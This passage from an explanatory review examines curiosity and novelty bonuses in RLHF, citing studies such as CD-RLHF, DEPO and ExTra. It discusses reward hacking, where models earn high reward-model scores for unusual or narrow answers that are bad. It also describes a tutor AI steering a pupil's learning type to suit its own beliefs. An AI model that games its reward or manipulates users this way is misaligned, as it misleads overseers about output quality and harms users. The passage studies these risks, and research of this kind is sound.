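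The theory also assumes that a user's type stays fixed. A tutor that can change how a pupil likes to learn could make its beliefs about the pupil more accurate by steering the pupil towards a type it already recognises. Armstrong and colleagues described the same problem using the example of a child who chooses which parent to ask.

### Unusual answers and unreliable scores

A reward model is trained on human judgments of answers, few of which are unusual, so it has to extrapolate to score unusual ones. A novelty bonus makes the language model produce more of these answers.

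A curiosity bonus and a mistake by the reward model multiply each other's effect on an answer's probability. By the formula for the best policy, an extra reward of 0.1 from either source at λ = 0.05 makes an answer 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. An unusual answer that receives 0.1 from each becomes about 55 times as likely. The penalty limits how likely such an answer can become, but the bonus counteracts the penalty.

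Sun and colleagues showed that a badly placed bonus can interfere with the taught reward. When they applied the bonus to every token in the summaries instead of about 20% of them, the average score from the reward model fell from 0.95 to 0.88, and the summaries became no more varied. This differs from the failure described above, in which the reward model would give high scores to bad answers.

Other results from the CD-RLHF study are mildly reassuring about whether the bonus mainly led the models to exploit the reward model. If it had, an independent judge should have rated their answers lower than those from ordinary training. GPT-4 rated them higher on average for all four models, using questions from outside the training data. For Gemma-2B, the average was 5.68 out of 10, compared with 5.35 for ordinary training. However, GPT-4 may have its own blind spots, and the study's human judges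 compared only how varied the answers were.

In a separate test judged by GPT-4, DEPO's answers also scored higher than DPO's, at 41.6 against 36.1. With the usual penalty, two versions of the general exploratory bonus scored higher than training without the bonus, and one scored lower. In both studies, another reward model continued to judge the models' new answers during training. This should help correct mistakes about unusual answers, but that reward model may also be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

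None of these studies had people judge a model's most unusual answers and compared their judgements with the reward model's scores. That would be the most direct test of the risk.

Even without a bonus, training can raise a model's scores but not the quality of its output. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, using a language model to score the stories against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve compared with the original model's. Their alternative method compares stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps. People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and the output also stayed more varied. A loss of variety may therefore indicate that a model has found a narrow way to earn high scores. A novelty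 bonus might make that harder, but Motwani and colleagues did not test one.

The risk is smaller when a program can check the answers, because it applies the same test to familiar and unusual ones. It also allows a stricter rule. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give a novelty bonus only to correct answers:

1 − similarity to the closest earlier answer

If the closest earlier answer has a similarity of 0.8, a correct answer earns a bonus of 0.2 and a wrong one earns none. On six sets of mathematics problems, this bonus raised average accuracy from 47.1% with GRPO alone to 51.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%, so the model gained variety without losing accuracy. The same rule would protect much less against rewarding bad answers if a reward model judged them, because it might score a bad unusual answer as good. Tuyls and colleagues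 list exploration without checkable rewards as an open problem, because the method would also have to prevent reward hacking.

Checking answers automatically doesn't remove the problem completely, because many programs check only the final answer. A strange, faulty argument that happens to reach the right number therefore earns both the taught reward and the curiosity bonus. Even in mathematics, MERCI needed a filter for irrelevant text.

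The training experiments with these bonuses all used models with at most about eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The selection results from Tuyls and colleagues suggest that larger models may have better internal representations of what is new, but larger models may also be better at finding unusual answers that a reward model scores too highly.
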